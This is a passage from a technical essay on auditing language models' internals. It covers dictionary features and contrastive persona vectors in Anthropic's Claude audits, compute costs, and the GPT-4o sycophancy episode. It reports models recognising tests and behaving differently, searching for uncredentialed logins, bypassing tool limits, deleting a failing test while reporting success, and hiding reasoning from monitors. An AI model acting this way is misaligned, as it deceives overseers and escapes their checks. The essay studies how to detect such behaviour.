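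Choosing these four features took judgement, because the same top-ten lists also include word fragments, colons in structured data and programming syntax. A feature for sexual role-play ranked first on the financial-crime scenarios and appeared in two other lists, but Anthropic didn't pursue it in its analysis. People, rather than the automatic naming system, labelled all four chosen features. The researchers also had a reason to look for this theme, because they had already seen the model say increasingly often during training that it was being tested. The dictionary therefore gave them internal evidence for a trend they already knew about, which is a weaker result than discovering an unknown trait.

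The check on the dictionary was also limited. Anthropic confirmed that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots, but Galichin and colleagues found that a dictionary can still reconstruct activations fairly well when its features fire on different inputs. This problem may have been smaller in Anthropic's audit, because two snapshots from the same post-training run probably differ less than the base and chat models in that study.

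Other changes matched what behavioural tests had shown. Features for factual explanation grew stronger on prompts that test for sycophancy, and the model had become less sycophantic. Two features weakened on the misalignment scenarios, one for mystical and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. No feature for deception or secrecy stood out among the changes, although Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule deception out.

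The researchers also compared models without using a dictionary. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between two models' scores:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}).$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the new model, at $\alpha = -1$ it is the old one, and at $\alpha = 1$ it exaggerates whatever has changed. The exaggerated model said more often, and often sooner, that the honeypots were tests. It was also blunter, sometimes opening its reply to a mistaken user by offering a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this came from training against sycophancy. An auditor might not put a side effect like bluntness on a list of traits beforehand, but the auditors could see it by reading the output.

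### Testing the features by inhibition and probing

A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic's researchers inhibited evaluation awareness by subtracting related directions from the activations while the model worked. They used ten dictionary features and four contrastive vectors. Four of the features came from the snapshot comparison. The researchers found the other six by less systematic methods, such as looking for features whose directions resembled the contrastive vectors. The contrastive vectors came from pairs of short statements, for example that a scenario is fictional and that it is real.

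On 100 honeypot prompts, the unmodified model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never took the misaligned action. Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often. Inhibiting some of them also led to misaligned actions, on at most 8–9% of prompts. Inhibiting ten random dictionary features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, led to none. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts without any inhibition, so awareness of testing seems to explain only part of the newer model's improvement.

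Inhibition raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent on research sabotage but left it at zero on financial crimes. An earlier snapshot was more sensitive, and it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4 when some of the directions were inhibited. Anthropic also considers another explanation, that a direction might mix awareness of testing with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting it weakens both. Its researchers think this is unlikely because neither the contrasting statements nor the features' top examples refer to good or bad conduct.

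The experiment can't show which tool works better, because the researchers gave all the dictionary features a standard length but left the contrastive vectors at varying lengths, and they tuned the strengths by hand. In longer simulated conversations, the dictionary feature for fake or suspicious content and the contrastive vector for fictional versus real both increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

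Anthropic also tested whether how strongly the features are naturally active predicts behaviour, using the earlier snapshot and ten responses to each honeypot prompt. The four features modestly distinguished responses that mentioned testing from those that didn't. Among those that didn't, the features predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance, and they did worse when measured on the prompts alone. Evidently, a feature can top a ranking of changes and alter behaviour when removed, yet poorly predict what the model will do on a given occasion.

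### Choosing features with contrasting prompts for Claude Opus 4.6

Five months later, Anthropic was using labelled examples to choose its dictionary features. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an automated pipeline that takes a list of concepts, including evaluation awareness, deception and distress, generates contrasting pairs of texts for each, and identifies the corresponding features. The researchers then monitored these features on a fraction of the post-training transcripts and used a Claude model to sort through the flagged transcripts.

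As on AxBench, labelled examples are a better guide to a feature than its published name. But someone has to name a concept before labelling examples of it, so for those concepts this approach gives up the dictionary's main advantage, which is finding concepts that no one has named in advance.

Even a well-chosen feature can mislead researchers about a model's intent. In one test, a tool gave the model a wrong answer to a maths problem, 492, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Because features related to bugs and deception were active, the researchers suspected that the model meant to deceive. They traced which features had influenced the answer and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this result had outweighed the tool's output. The deception features became active only after the model had written the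 number. Anthropic concludes that the model didn't substitute the answer in order to deceive, but that it afterwards represented what it had done as misleading. A monitor that counted activations of deception features would have wrongly recorded an intentional deception.

The Opus 4.6 audit also compared features across several post-training checkpoints, while the Sonnet 4.5 audit had compared two. The researchers read through the features that had changed most. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy had strengthened on honesty tests, and features for scepticism about supernatural claims had strengthened on sycophancy tests. Features for AIs in science fiction had weakened on misalignment scenarios. Anthropic found nothing especially concerning.

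A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content had also risen significantly during training across a wide range of tests. In the behavioural audit, however, Opus 4.6 showed less spiritual behaviour than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. These results don't contradict each other, because the first follows a single model through training and the second compares two finished models. But an auditor who had seen only the feature result might have concluded that Opus 4.6 was more spiritual than Opus 4.5.

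For inhibition, the researchers stopped using individual dictionary features and relied on four contrastive vectors. Only one had more than a small effect. It came from a contrast already used on Sonnet 4.5, between an assistant undergoing testing and one having an ordinary conversation. The researchers thus followed part of the proposed method for evaluation awareness. A comparison of features had drawn attention to it in one model, and they represented it with contrastive vectors in the next. However, they used those vectors to change behaviour rather than to measure evaluation awareness at each checkpoint.

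### The monitoring pipeline for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic expanded the monitoring for its next major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, sets out a procedure that ran on transcripts from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards:

1. An automated pipeline builds contrasting pairs for concepts on a list, such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and uses them to identify dictionary features.
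2. Researchers add features that caught their attention while they were reading individual transcripts.
3. They periodically sample transcripts from training and record the maximum strength of each feature on each transcript.
4. They flag a transcript if that maximum falls in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
5. Claude groups the flagged transcripts and removes groups in which the feature fired for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing a story about it. People review the most concerning groups that remain.

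This procedure largely reverses the proposal. For the concepts on its list, Anthropic uses labelled contrasts to choose features, then uses those features for repeated measurement. Step two is closer to the proposal because a feature noticed in a transcript may suggest an unlisted concept, but Anthropic still uses the feature itself for monitoring.

Part of this design's appeal is probably that running a dictionary on a transcript measures all its features at once. Each feature also comes with its top-activating texts, which help a reviewer see why it fired. Anthropic doesn't compare its features with contrastive directions on the same transcripts, so readers can't tell from the card whether using features instead made the monitoring more accurate.

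The pipeline also looks for something different from a trait reading. It takes a maximum, where a trait reading takes a mean. One brief moment of scheming in a long task would barely move a mean over all its tokens, but it could easily produce a high maximum. For a slow change in character the maximum is less suitable, partly because it depends on length. Suppose that each stretch of 10,000 tokens has an independent 1% chance of containing an activation strong enough to raise a flag. A transcript of 40,000 tokens is then flagged with probability

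$$1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%.$$

If training made the model work four times as long on each task, the number of flags would nearly quadruple even if the model's character stayed the same. The auditor would have to compare transcripts of similar length or count flags per token.

The threshold is also relative, because it flags about 1% of the calibration set for each feature, whatever that set contains. A rise in flags from 1% to 3% would be evidence of change if the auditor kept the same calibration set throughout training. But if the auditor drew a new set from each checkpoint, the rate would stay near 1% even if the whole model became more deceptive. Anthropic uses the flags to find episodes worth reading and doesn't report their frequency as a trend.

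In one episode, a feature for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched for material about how its work would be scored. In another, features for snooping and for bypassing security fired as the model got around a limit on its tools. In a third, a fault in the training task had left the model without a tool it needed, and a feature for guilt and shame fired while the model considered a substitute. The substitute was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. A judge model that read only the finished work could easily have missed this third case. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that the pipeline revealed, but it never used the features directly as a training signal.

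The researchers chose these few examples from many because they were interesting. They show that the pipeline can lead people to behaviour they want to know about, but how often it fails is unclear because Anthropic reports neither the share of flags that turned out to be uninteresting nor the number of bad episodes that raised no flag. Estimating the number of missed episodes would require people to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. AuditBench avoids this problem by planting known behaviours in its models, but these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

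### When a feature rises, and when a persona vector does

Even a correct flag doesn't show what the feature was doing. Anthropic's researchers studied an episode in which an early version of Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it hadn't been given. Amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code strongly suppressed the search, often because the model stopped and refused to continue. Inhibiting the same feature also suppressed the search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, while stronger amplification produced refusals.

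Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the idea of a forbidden act and a sense that it is bad. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the unsafe-code feature all represented negative, high-arousal emotions, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" the closest, although the highest similarities were only 0.13. A rise in the feature's mean strength during training could therefore mean that the model had become more inclined to take risks or more alert to them. A calibration that fits a straight line between the feature's strength and the model's behaviour would not distinguish between the two.

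The researchers compared behaviour before and after post-training. They took transcripts in which the trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the base model and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness increased most in the final model, while concealment and destructive actions fell modestly. The base model's behaviour is hard to interpret because a trained model wrote the opening of each transcript, which may have made the base model more likely to misbehave.

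The auditors could not trace these changes to particular features. The effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training, and they found no clear relation between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its strength had shifted. A simple text search of the training data was sometimes more helpful, because it found examples that had directly rewarded the behaviour. These results are among the strongest practical evidence in the cards against treating a dictionary feature as a fixed measure.

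In the same investigation, Anthropic extracted persona vectors, which are contrastive directions for character traits. Steering with the vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, while steering with vectors for calm, positive emotions had the opposite effect. Consistent with this, the persona vectors linked to rigour were less active in the steps before a destructive action than in the steps before a harmless pause to think, in otherwise similar transcripts.

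The researchers then compared the base and final models on the same opening text. The emotion vectors had mostly similar activations in both models, but the rigour vectors were more active in the final model. This is the closest any of the three audits comes to the proposed measurement, which reads a named character trait along a contrastive direction before and after training. The increase is consistent with the modest fall in destructive actions. However, two measurements can't show when the change happened, and Anthropic didn't fit the readings to measured behaviour as Nghiem and colleagues did. Anthropic also doesn't report using a dictionary to discover rigour, so the example supports using contrastive directions for measurement more than it supports using dictionary features for discovery.

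### A noisy direction for evaluation awareness

Anthropic also tried to measure evaluation awareness that Mythos Preview did not state in its output. It compared a contrastive direction with an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. The transcripts came from automated audits, in which one model tests another in simulated situations. Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring.

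The researchers applied the verbalizer at the token just before each of the model's replies, then graded its descriptions for signs that the model took the situation for a test. The descriptions showed no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, were ambiguous in 9.4% and showed some awareness in 7.6%, usually without any mention of it in the reply. As a control, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company. The descriptions suggested unspoken awareness in only seven of these, or roughly 0.3%. This gap suggests that the verbalizer doesn't describe every situation as a test. Ordinary coding is an easy control, though, and Anthropic notes that false reports might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

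The contrastive direction came from synthetic pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without an explicit statement that it was a test. The direction was "somewhat noisy", and its readings correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results.

The choice of examples may explain much of this. The direction came from prompts that openly announce a test, but the researchers applied it to transcripts from which they had removed such announcements. A direction for the *mention* of testing may not respond to an unspoken suspicion of it, just as the hypothetical "sycophancy" direction discussed earlier partly measured cheerfulness. An auditor could instead contrast realistic situations with contrived ones that never mention a test, but the resulting direction might measure how contrived a situation is, whether or not the model has noticed.

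The verbalizer could also have been the less accurate of the two. Anthropic warns that verbalizers can invent details, and nobody knows how many of the turns involved awareness, so a weak correlation can't show which method is less accurate. The card gives four examples that both methods flagged, and Anthropic treats the agreement as a reason for greater confidence in those cases. Some overlap would occur by chance, however. If the two methods were unrelated, a verbalizer that flags 7.6% of turns would still flag about 38 of the 500 turns in the top 5% of 10,000 on the contrastive direction.

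The same worry applies to agreement among tools in general. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later audit, argues that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic built the verbalizer from an earlier version of Mythos Preview and used Claude to sort the transcripts that the feature monitor flagged.

Contrastive vectors for related concepts were more useful for steering. In an earlier version of the model, inhibiting vectors for three concepts (test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed) made the model talk less about testing. It also moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

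### A missing feature for grader awareness

The dictionary also had a gap. During training, Mythos Preview occasionally seemed to be thinking about how a grader would judge its work without writing about grading. In one case, it broke a restriction on how to do a task and left a misleading sign that it had complied. In another, it removed a test that its own changes had broken and later reported success without mentioning the removal. In the second case, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, including worries about a penalty.

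The dictionary picked up part of this. A feature for knowingly breaking rules fired at the key moment, along with features suggesting that the act might be harmful or illegal. No feature for grader awareness appeared. Because the verbalizer's output mentioned grading on so many tokens, Anthropic's researchers were inclined to trust it and suspected that the dictionary was too small to include a feature for the concept.

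That is plausible, because a small dictionary has room only for the patterns that most reduce reconstruction error, and thoughts about graders may be rare in the text used to fit it. But the concept could also be spread over several features whose names refer to something else. Or the verbalizer could have added details from context, since the instructions for the second task offered the model a reward for making certain tests pass. The researchers didn't check whether thoughts of a grader had influenced what the model did.

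Once the concept has a name, an auditor could test for it with little effort using a contrastive direction, though Anthropic doesn't report doing so. The auditor could write pairs of tasks that are identical except that a grader will check one of them, build a direction from the difference in activations, and see whether activation along it rises on the tokens where the verbalizer's output mentioned grading. Some pairs should imply the grader without naming it, to avoid repeating the problem with evaluation awareness. If the activation rose on those tokens, the dictionary had probably missed something real. If it didn't rise, the verbalizer's account would seem less reliable, though a badly chosen contrast could also explain the result.

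In the division of labour between the two tools, the dictionary is supposed to find what the auditor hasn't thought of. In this case another instrument found it, and an auditor relying on the dictionary alone would have concluded that the model broke the rules without thinking about an audience.

### Later models

Anthropic has continued to examine its models' internals. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the same kind of white-box monitoring as the one for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, has about four pages on white-box analyses, compared with more than thirty for Mythos Preview. These pages are in a chapter on the reliability of the alignment assessment, which also includes a check for deliberate underperformance. The card covers grader awareness separately in its review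 of training data, now in the form that the model puts into words.

In that card, character traits appear under the automated behavioural audit, where judge models score conversations. The card's summary gives no trait readings across checkpoints, but it does give a reason to want them. Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A monitor that reads activations might catch a thought that the model keeps out of its text.

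Anthropic's public summaries also rely on behaviour to compare one model with the next. Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 in about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model look for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight. A developer that already runs tests like these has a repeated behavioural measure of sycophancy.

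## Dictionary compute against labelling cost

A developer that already runs good behavioural tests has to decide whether a dictionary is worth the extra money. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) notes that dictionaries can be "highly expensive and difficult to train", unlike steering vectors and probes. This is a fair comparison of the costs of building the tools, but it leaves out calibration, which an auditor who wants an alarm has to pay for whichever tool supplies the readings.

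### What developers have spent on dictionaries

To build a dictionary, the auditor runs the model over billions of tokens of text and collects the activations at one layer, a step known as harvesting. The auditor either saves the activations to disk or feeds them straight into dictionary training. After training, a language model names the features. When the underlying model changes, the auditor may have to repeat some or all of these steps.

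At the low end, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training one language-model dictionary took about 24 hours on a single A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted much larger dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. With other settings fixed, compute grows with the number of features times the number of training steps. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest. The largest therefore had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that fired on the sample.

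In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a dictionary of 16 million features to GPT-4 using 40 billion tokens. Changes to the training method cut the share of dead features to 7%, but the team still lacked the compute to train until the dictionary stopped improving. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted the next token about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

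Outsiders can't work out how much compute either project used. The compute needed to harvest activations depends directly on model size, and Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, nor OpenAI the size of GPT-4. Anthropic also left the units off some of its plots.

Google DeepMind (2024) reports that Gemma Scope, its suite of dictionaries for the open Gemma 2 models, took more than 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and about 15% as much as training Gemma 2 9B. Training GPT-3 took roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations (single additions or multiplications), so the suite took about $6 \times 10^{22}$. But the suite contains more than 2,000 dictionaries, with several versions for every layer and sublayer of two models. The average is about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per dictionary, and an auditor who works at one layer needs only one dictionary. Training a dictionary of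 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight older Google chips, so training on 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

The project also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. The activations of Gemma 2 9B at a single location for 8 billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. Storing them therefore makes sense for a team that expects to try several dictionary sizes or settings. A team that knows its settings in advance can train on activations as the model produces them and store almost nothing.

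*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor suite, which covers five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and includes dictionaries of up to a million features. Some of the dictionaries span several layers. Without optimisation, their compute grows with the square of the number of layers, but an auditor looking for traits at one layer does not need them. Google DeepMind (2025) offers the suite to outside researchers for auditing AI agents and studying problems such as sycophancy. Other developers have also released dictionaries. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests six from Qwen Scope, each with 65,536 features, for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. An auditor of one of these open models can download a dictionary for free.

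### An estimate for a large model

For a closed model, the developer has to build the dictionary. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and is dense, meaning it uses all of them on every token. The auditor reads activations two-thirds of the way through the layers, where each activation has 8,192 entries, and fits a million features to 40 billion tokens. This is generous, since Lieberum and colleagues used 16 billion tokens for dictionaries of that size.

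Running a network takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because working out how to adjust the parameters costs roughly twice as much as running the network. The dictionary has an encoder and a decoder, each with 8,192 × 1,000,000 parameters, so training it costs

$$6 \times (2 \times 8{,}192 \times 10^{6}) \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \approx 3.9 \times 10^{21}$$

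operations. Harvesting requires only the first two-thirds of the model:

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \approx 5.3 \times 10^{21}.$$

The dictionary's total compute is about $9.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations. If a chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour, that is about 6,400 chip-hours, or $19,000. If the developer pretrained the model on 10 trillion tokens, using $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, the dictionary adds about 0.15% to the pretraining compute. Storing all the activations at 32-bit precision would take 1.3 petabytes.

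A persona vector for the same model might need 2,000 responses of 300 tokens each. Nghiem and colleagues generated that many when they rebuilt Anthropic's "evil" vector for comparison. The cost is

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 2{,}000 \times 300 = 1.2 \times 10^{17}$$

operations, about five minutes on the same chip. In practice it would take longer, because chips generate text less efficiently than they read it. The saved activations, one average per response, would fit in 65 megabytes. By this count, a dictionary costs as much as 77,000 persona vectors.

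Naming features adds less compute than one might expect. If the naming model is as large as the audited one and processes 3,000 tokens per feature, naming all million features takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Naming only the 1,000 top-ranked features takes a thousandth of that. Checking the names is more demanding. Gao and colleagues found it extremely expensive to use GPT-4 to test whether an explanation is too broad, so they used a cheaper method that can describe only simple token patterns.

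### What the contrastive direction leaves unpaid

Extracting a direction needs few human labels, or none, because language models can write the prompts and judge the responses. Judging the responses may take more compute than generating them. A judge as large as the audited model uses about $6 \times 10^{17}$ operations if it reads 700 tokens per call and scores each response for both the trait and coherence.

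Nghiem and colleagues used less compute for their own seven directions, because they read activations before the reply and so didn't need to generate responses. Each direction took 300 prompts, which would require a few times $10^{15}$ operations on the hypothetical large model. Some human work remained, because the researchers refined the system prompts that Claude Haiku had drafted. When they built the directions from random sets of three prompts per side instead of all five, the alarm missed 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints on average, up from 1.8%, and 7.4% in the worst case.

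Choosing a layer and validating the directions required generating more text. For each trait and candidate layer, the researchers steered the model both ways at four strengths on 20 prompts, producing 160 responses. With seven traits and four layers, the total would be 4,480.

Most of the judge calls go to calibration. With 156 checkpoints per model, 72 answers at each and two GPT-4o scores per answer, calibrating one model took about 22,000 calls, and calibrating all four took about 90,000. A cheaper judge might be good enough. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade the final answers of the 36 test runs, its grades matched GPT-4o's on whether each run was dangerous, though they matched less well on individual answers.

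More precise labels would cost more. If the true misalignment rate is 6%, the standard error with 72 answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{72}} \approx 2.8$$

percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 560 answers per checkpoint, nearly eight times as many.

The auditor also needs training runs that went wrong. Only 167 of the 624 calibration checkpoints were dangerous, and they were unevenly spread among the models. In the test that removed all harmful-advice data from calibration, Mistral still had 98 dangerous calibration checkpoints, and its alarm missed 1.0% of the dangerous test checkpoints. Llama and Gemma had 29 each, and their alarms missed 5.1% and 6.5%. Qwen had eight, and its alarm missed 31.7%. The models differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that a handful of dangerous checkpoints is too few for calibration.

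The table puts these items on the same scale for the hypothetical large model, assuming fine-tuning examples of 400 tokens, neutral prompts of 50 tokens, and the same judge as above.

| Item | Operations | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting activations | $5.3 \times 10^{21}$ | Each dictionary |
| Training the dictionary | $3.9 \times 10^{21}$ | Each dictionary |
| Naming all features | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | Each dictionary |
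| Steering with 1,000 candidate features on 44 questions | $9 \times 10^{18}$ | Each search |
| Generating responses for a persona vector | $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ | Each trait |
| Judging those responses | $6 \times 10^{17}$ | Each trait |
| Calibrating an alarm on 12 short fine-tuning runs | $10^{19}$ | Each model and kind of training |
| Taking trait readings on 115 prompts | $8 \times 10^{14}$ | Each checkpoint |
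| Generating and judging 72 answers | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | Each checkpoint |

Calibration takes about 80 times as much compute as generating the responses for a persona vector. This is still only a thousandth of the compute for the dictionary, but only because the 12 runs are short. Because Nghiem and colleagues' alarm transferred poorly from LoRA to full fine-tuning, an alarm for a developer's real post-training would probably need examples from real post-training. If one such run takes 1% of the pretraining compute, or $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, producing a single bad run on purpose would take more compute than six dictionaries. A developer would more likely save the checkpoints from runs that went wrong by accident and calibrate on those.

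An auditor who wants to set a threshold on a dictionary feature's average strength needs the same judged checkpoints and bad runs as for a contrastive direction. The budget for any alarm should include calibration, but its cost is not a reason to prefer one tool over the other.

### Making the dictionary cheaper

Because only a few features are active on each token, most of the multiplications in training involve zeros. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, low-level programs that skip this work. In the limit, the only full-size calculation left is the encoder's first pass over each activation, which is one-sixth of the original training compute. On the large model, this would cut training compute from $3.9 \times 10^{21}$ to about $0.7 \times 10^{21}$. Total compute would fall by only about a third, because the kernels don't reduce the compute needed for harvesting.

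A smaller dictionary saves more compute if it also needs fewer tokens. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to level off grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Lieberum and colleagues used 8 billion tokens for 65,536 features. On the hypothetical model, a dictionary of that size would take about $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations, nearly all for harvesting.

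| Version | Operations per audit | Persona vectors for the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $9.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 77,000 |
| With ideal sparse kernels | $6.0 \times 10^{21}$ | 50,000 |
| 65,536 features, 8 billion tokens | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 9,300 |
| Original estimate, shared by 20 audits | $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 3,900 |
| Smaller dictionary, shared by 20 audits | $5.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 470 |

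Including the judge's compute in the total for each persona vector would divide the last column by nearly six. Under the most favourable assumptions, the ratio falls from 77,000 to about 80.

The smaller dictionary might not be worth using for discovery, however. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. A dictionary with 65,536 features would also be more likely to leave out a rare trait, as Anthropic's may have done with grader awareness. Sharing one dictionary among many audits avoids this drawback, but it works only if the dictionary still fits the later models.

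### Reusing a dictionary on later checkpoints

Refitting the original dictionary at each of 13 checkpoints would take about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That is twice the compute assumed for the post-training run the auditor is monitoring, so some reuse is unavoidable.

Lieberum and colleagues tested the simplest option, which is to reuse the base model's dictionaries without retraining them. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses, then replaced its activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions. Base-model dictionaries harmed the chat model's predictions almost as little as dictionaries trained on the chat model did, but they reproduced less of the variation in its activations. One explanation they suggest is that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of existing features but also adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token.

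Those new features could be the ones that matter to an auditor. A trait that appears in one conversation in a thousand would barely change average prediction quality, so a dictionary could pass this test without having a feature for that trait. Galichin and colleagues also found that good reconstruction does not prove that the old names still apply.

McDougall and colleagues continue training the base model's dictionary on the chat model's own responses to prompts from two public collections of conversations. This converges faster than training from scratch and lets researchers compare the two dictionaries directly. If 2 billion tokens were enough, the continued training would take 5% of the compute in the original estimate. The auditor would still need to recheck the names of any features already in use for monitoring.

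Both projects tested the step from a base model to a chat model. Neighbouring checkpoints in post-training usually differ much less, so reusing a dictionary between them is more plausible. A reasonable policy is to keep one dictionary fixed during a run, continue its training before a new search if the model has changed a lot, and refit it from scratch only for a newly pretrained model. Under this policy, the 20 audits in the table could be 20 checkpoints of a single model.

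### When a dictionary pays for itself

Measuring traits that already have names doesn't justify the compute a dictionary needs. Generating all the responses behind the 240 traits in *The Assistant Axis* with the large model would take about $7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, less than 1% of the original estimate for a dictionary. For measurement alone, a dictionary's fixed compute would look worthwhile only if an auditor wanted thousands of separate readings.

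Once a dictionary exists, however, using its features at a checkpoint takes hardly more compute than using contrastive directions, because both methods require running the model, which takes most of the compute. Encoding every token with all million features adds about 12%. With a ReLU or a fixed threshold, an auditor can compute a single feature alone, which takes about as much compute as one contrastive reading. With TopK, the auditor also has to know which features are strongest, but Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold works as well after training, provided it keeps no more features than TopK would. An auditor with a dictionary therefore needs a reason other than compute to build a new direction, such as better detection.

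The cost of discovery depends on how many traits the dictionary reveals. If building it costs $D$, each search costs $S$, and $n$ searches reveal $T$ real traits that nobody had listed, the cost per new trait is

$$\frac{D + nS}{T}.$$

With the original estimate, this comes to about $9 \times 10^{20}$ operations per trait if 20 searches reveal ten traits, and about $9 \times 10^{21}$ if they reveal one. Building and judging a persona vector for the new trait adds less than a thousandth to either figure.

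Whether this is worth paying depends on what the developer would lose by missing the trait. Let $L$ be that loss and $p$ the probability that the dictionary reveals a serious trait nothing else would have caught in time. The dictionary pays for itself when

$$pL > D + nS.$$

If the developer had to repeat a post-training run that takes $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, $p$ would have to exceed about 16% with the original estimate and 20 searches, or about 2% with the smaller dictionary. Harm to users would raise $L$ and lower both thresholds. Search methods that need less compute would lower $p$, because a trait they would have found anyway doesn't count. Anthropic's audits don't give a value for $p$. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, for instance, the researchers had already noticed the evaluation awareness that the dictionary helped them study.

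These sums also leave out staff costs. Lieberum and colleagues call their project a significant engineering challenge, and Gao and colleagues report that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scale. The chips cost $19,000, and a few weeks of an engineer's time could easily cost as much. A developer can spread that work over every model it trains, and an auditor of an open model with a published dictionary avoids most of it. A dictionary is hardest to justify for a one-off audit of a model that has none, especially if the auditor already has a short list of traits to check.

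## Traits a fixed list misses, and when to search again

Once a set of trait directions is in use, every checkpoint gets a reading for each direction. Flat readings show only that the mean activation hasn't moved along those directions. The model's character could still have changed, so flat readings aren't enough reason to skip a new search.

Any change $\Delta$ in the mean activation splits into two parts,

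$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{list}} + \Delta_{\perp}, \qquad d_t \cdot \Delta_{\perp} = 0 \ \text{ for every listed trait } t.$$

The component $\Delta_{\perp}$ is orthogonal to all the listed directions, so it can grow without limit without changing any reading, as at checkpoint C in the earlier worked example. Seven directions span at most seven of a model's 3,584 dimensions, so they would capture on average about 0.2% of the squared length of a change in a random direction. With 240 directions, the average share would be at most 6.7%.

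Real changes aren't random, and harmful traits tend to change together. This is partly why the alarm built by Nghiem and colleagues detected misalignment from unseen kinds of data. A fixed list can therefore detect an unlisted trait that overlaps with a listed one, though it will report the change under the listed trait's name. It is much less likely to detect a trait that overlaps little with any on the list.

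### A trait missing from the launch checks

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

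The update had generally done well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and none of the deployment evaluations tracked it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results from users, and later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

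This was a gap in behavioural tests. OpenAI doesn't describe using any activation monitor for the launch, so we can't tell from this episode whether one would have worked. OpenAI already knew about sycophancy. Its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and its published guide to model behaviour discouraged it. Someone needed to add the trait to the list, but didn't need a dictionary to identify it. The lists used by Nghiem and colleagues and in Anthropic's persona-vector work both include sycophancy.

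The episode is still a warning for auditors who rely on trait readings. Good results on other measures outweighed a vague complaint that turned out to be right, and a row of flat trait readings could easily outweigh a similar complaint.

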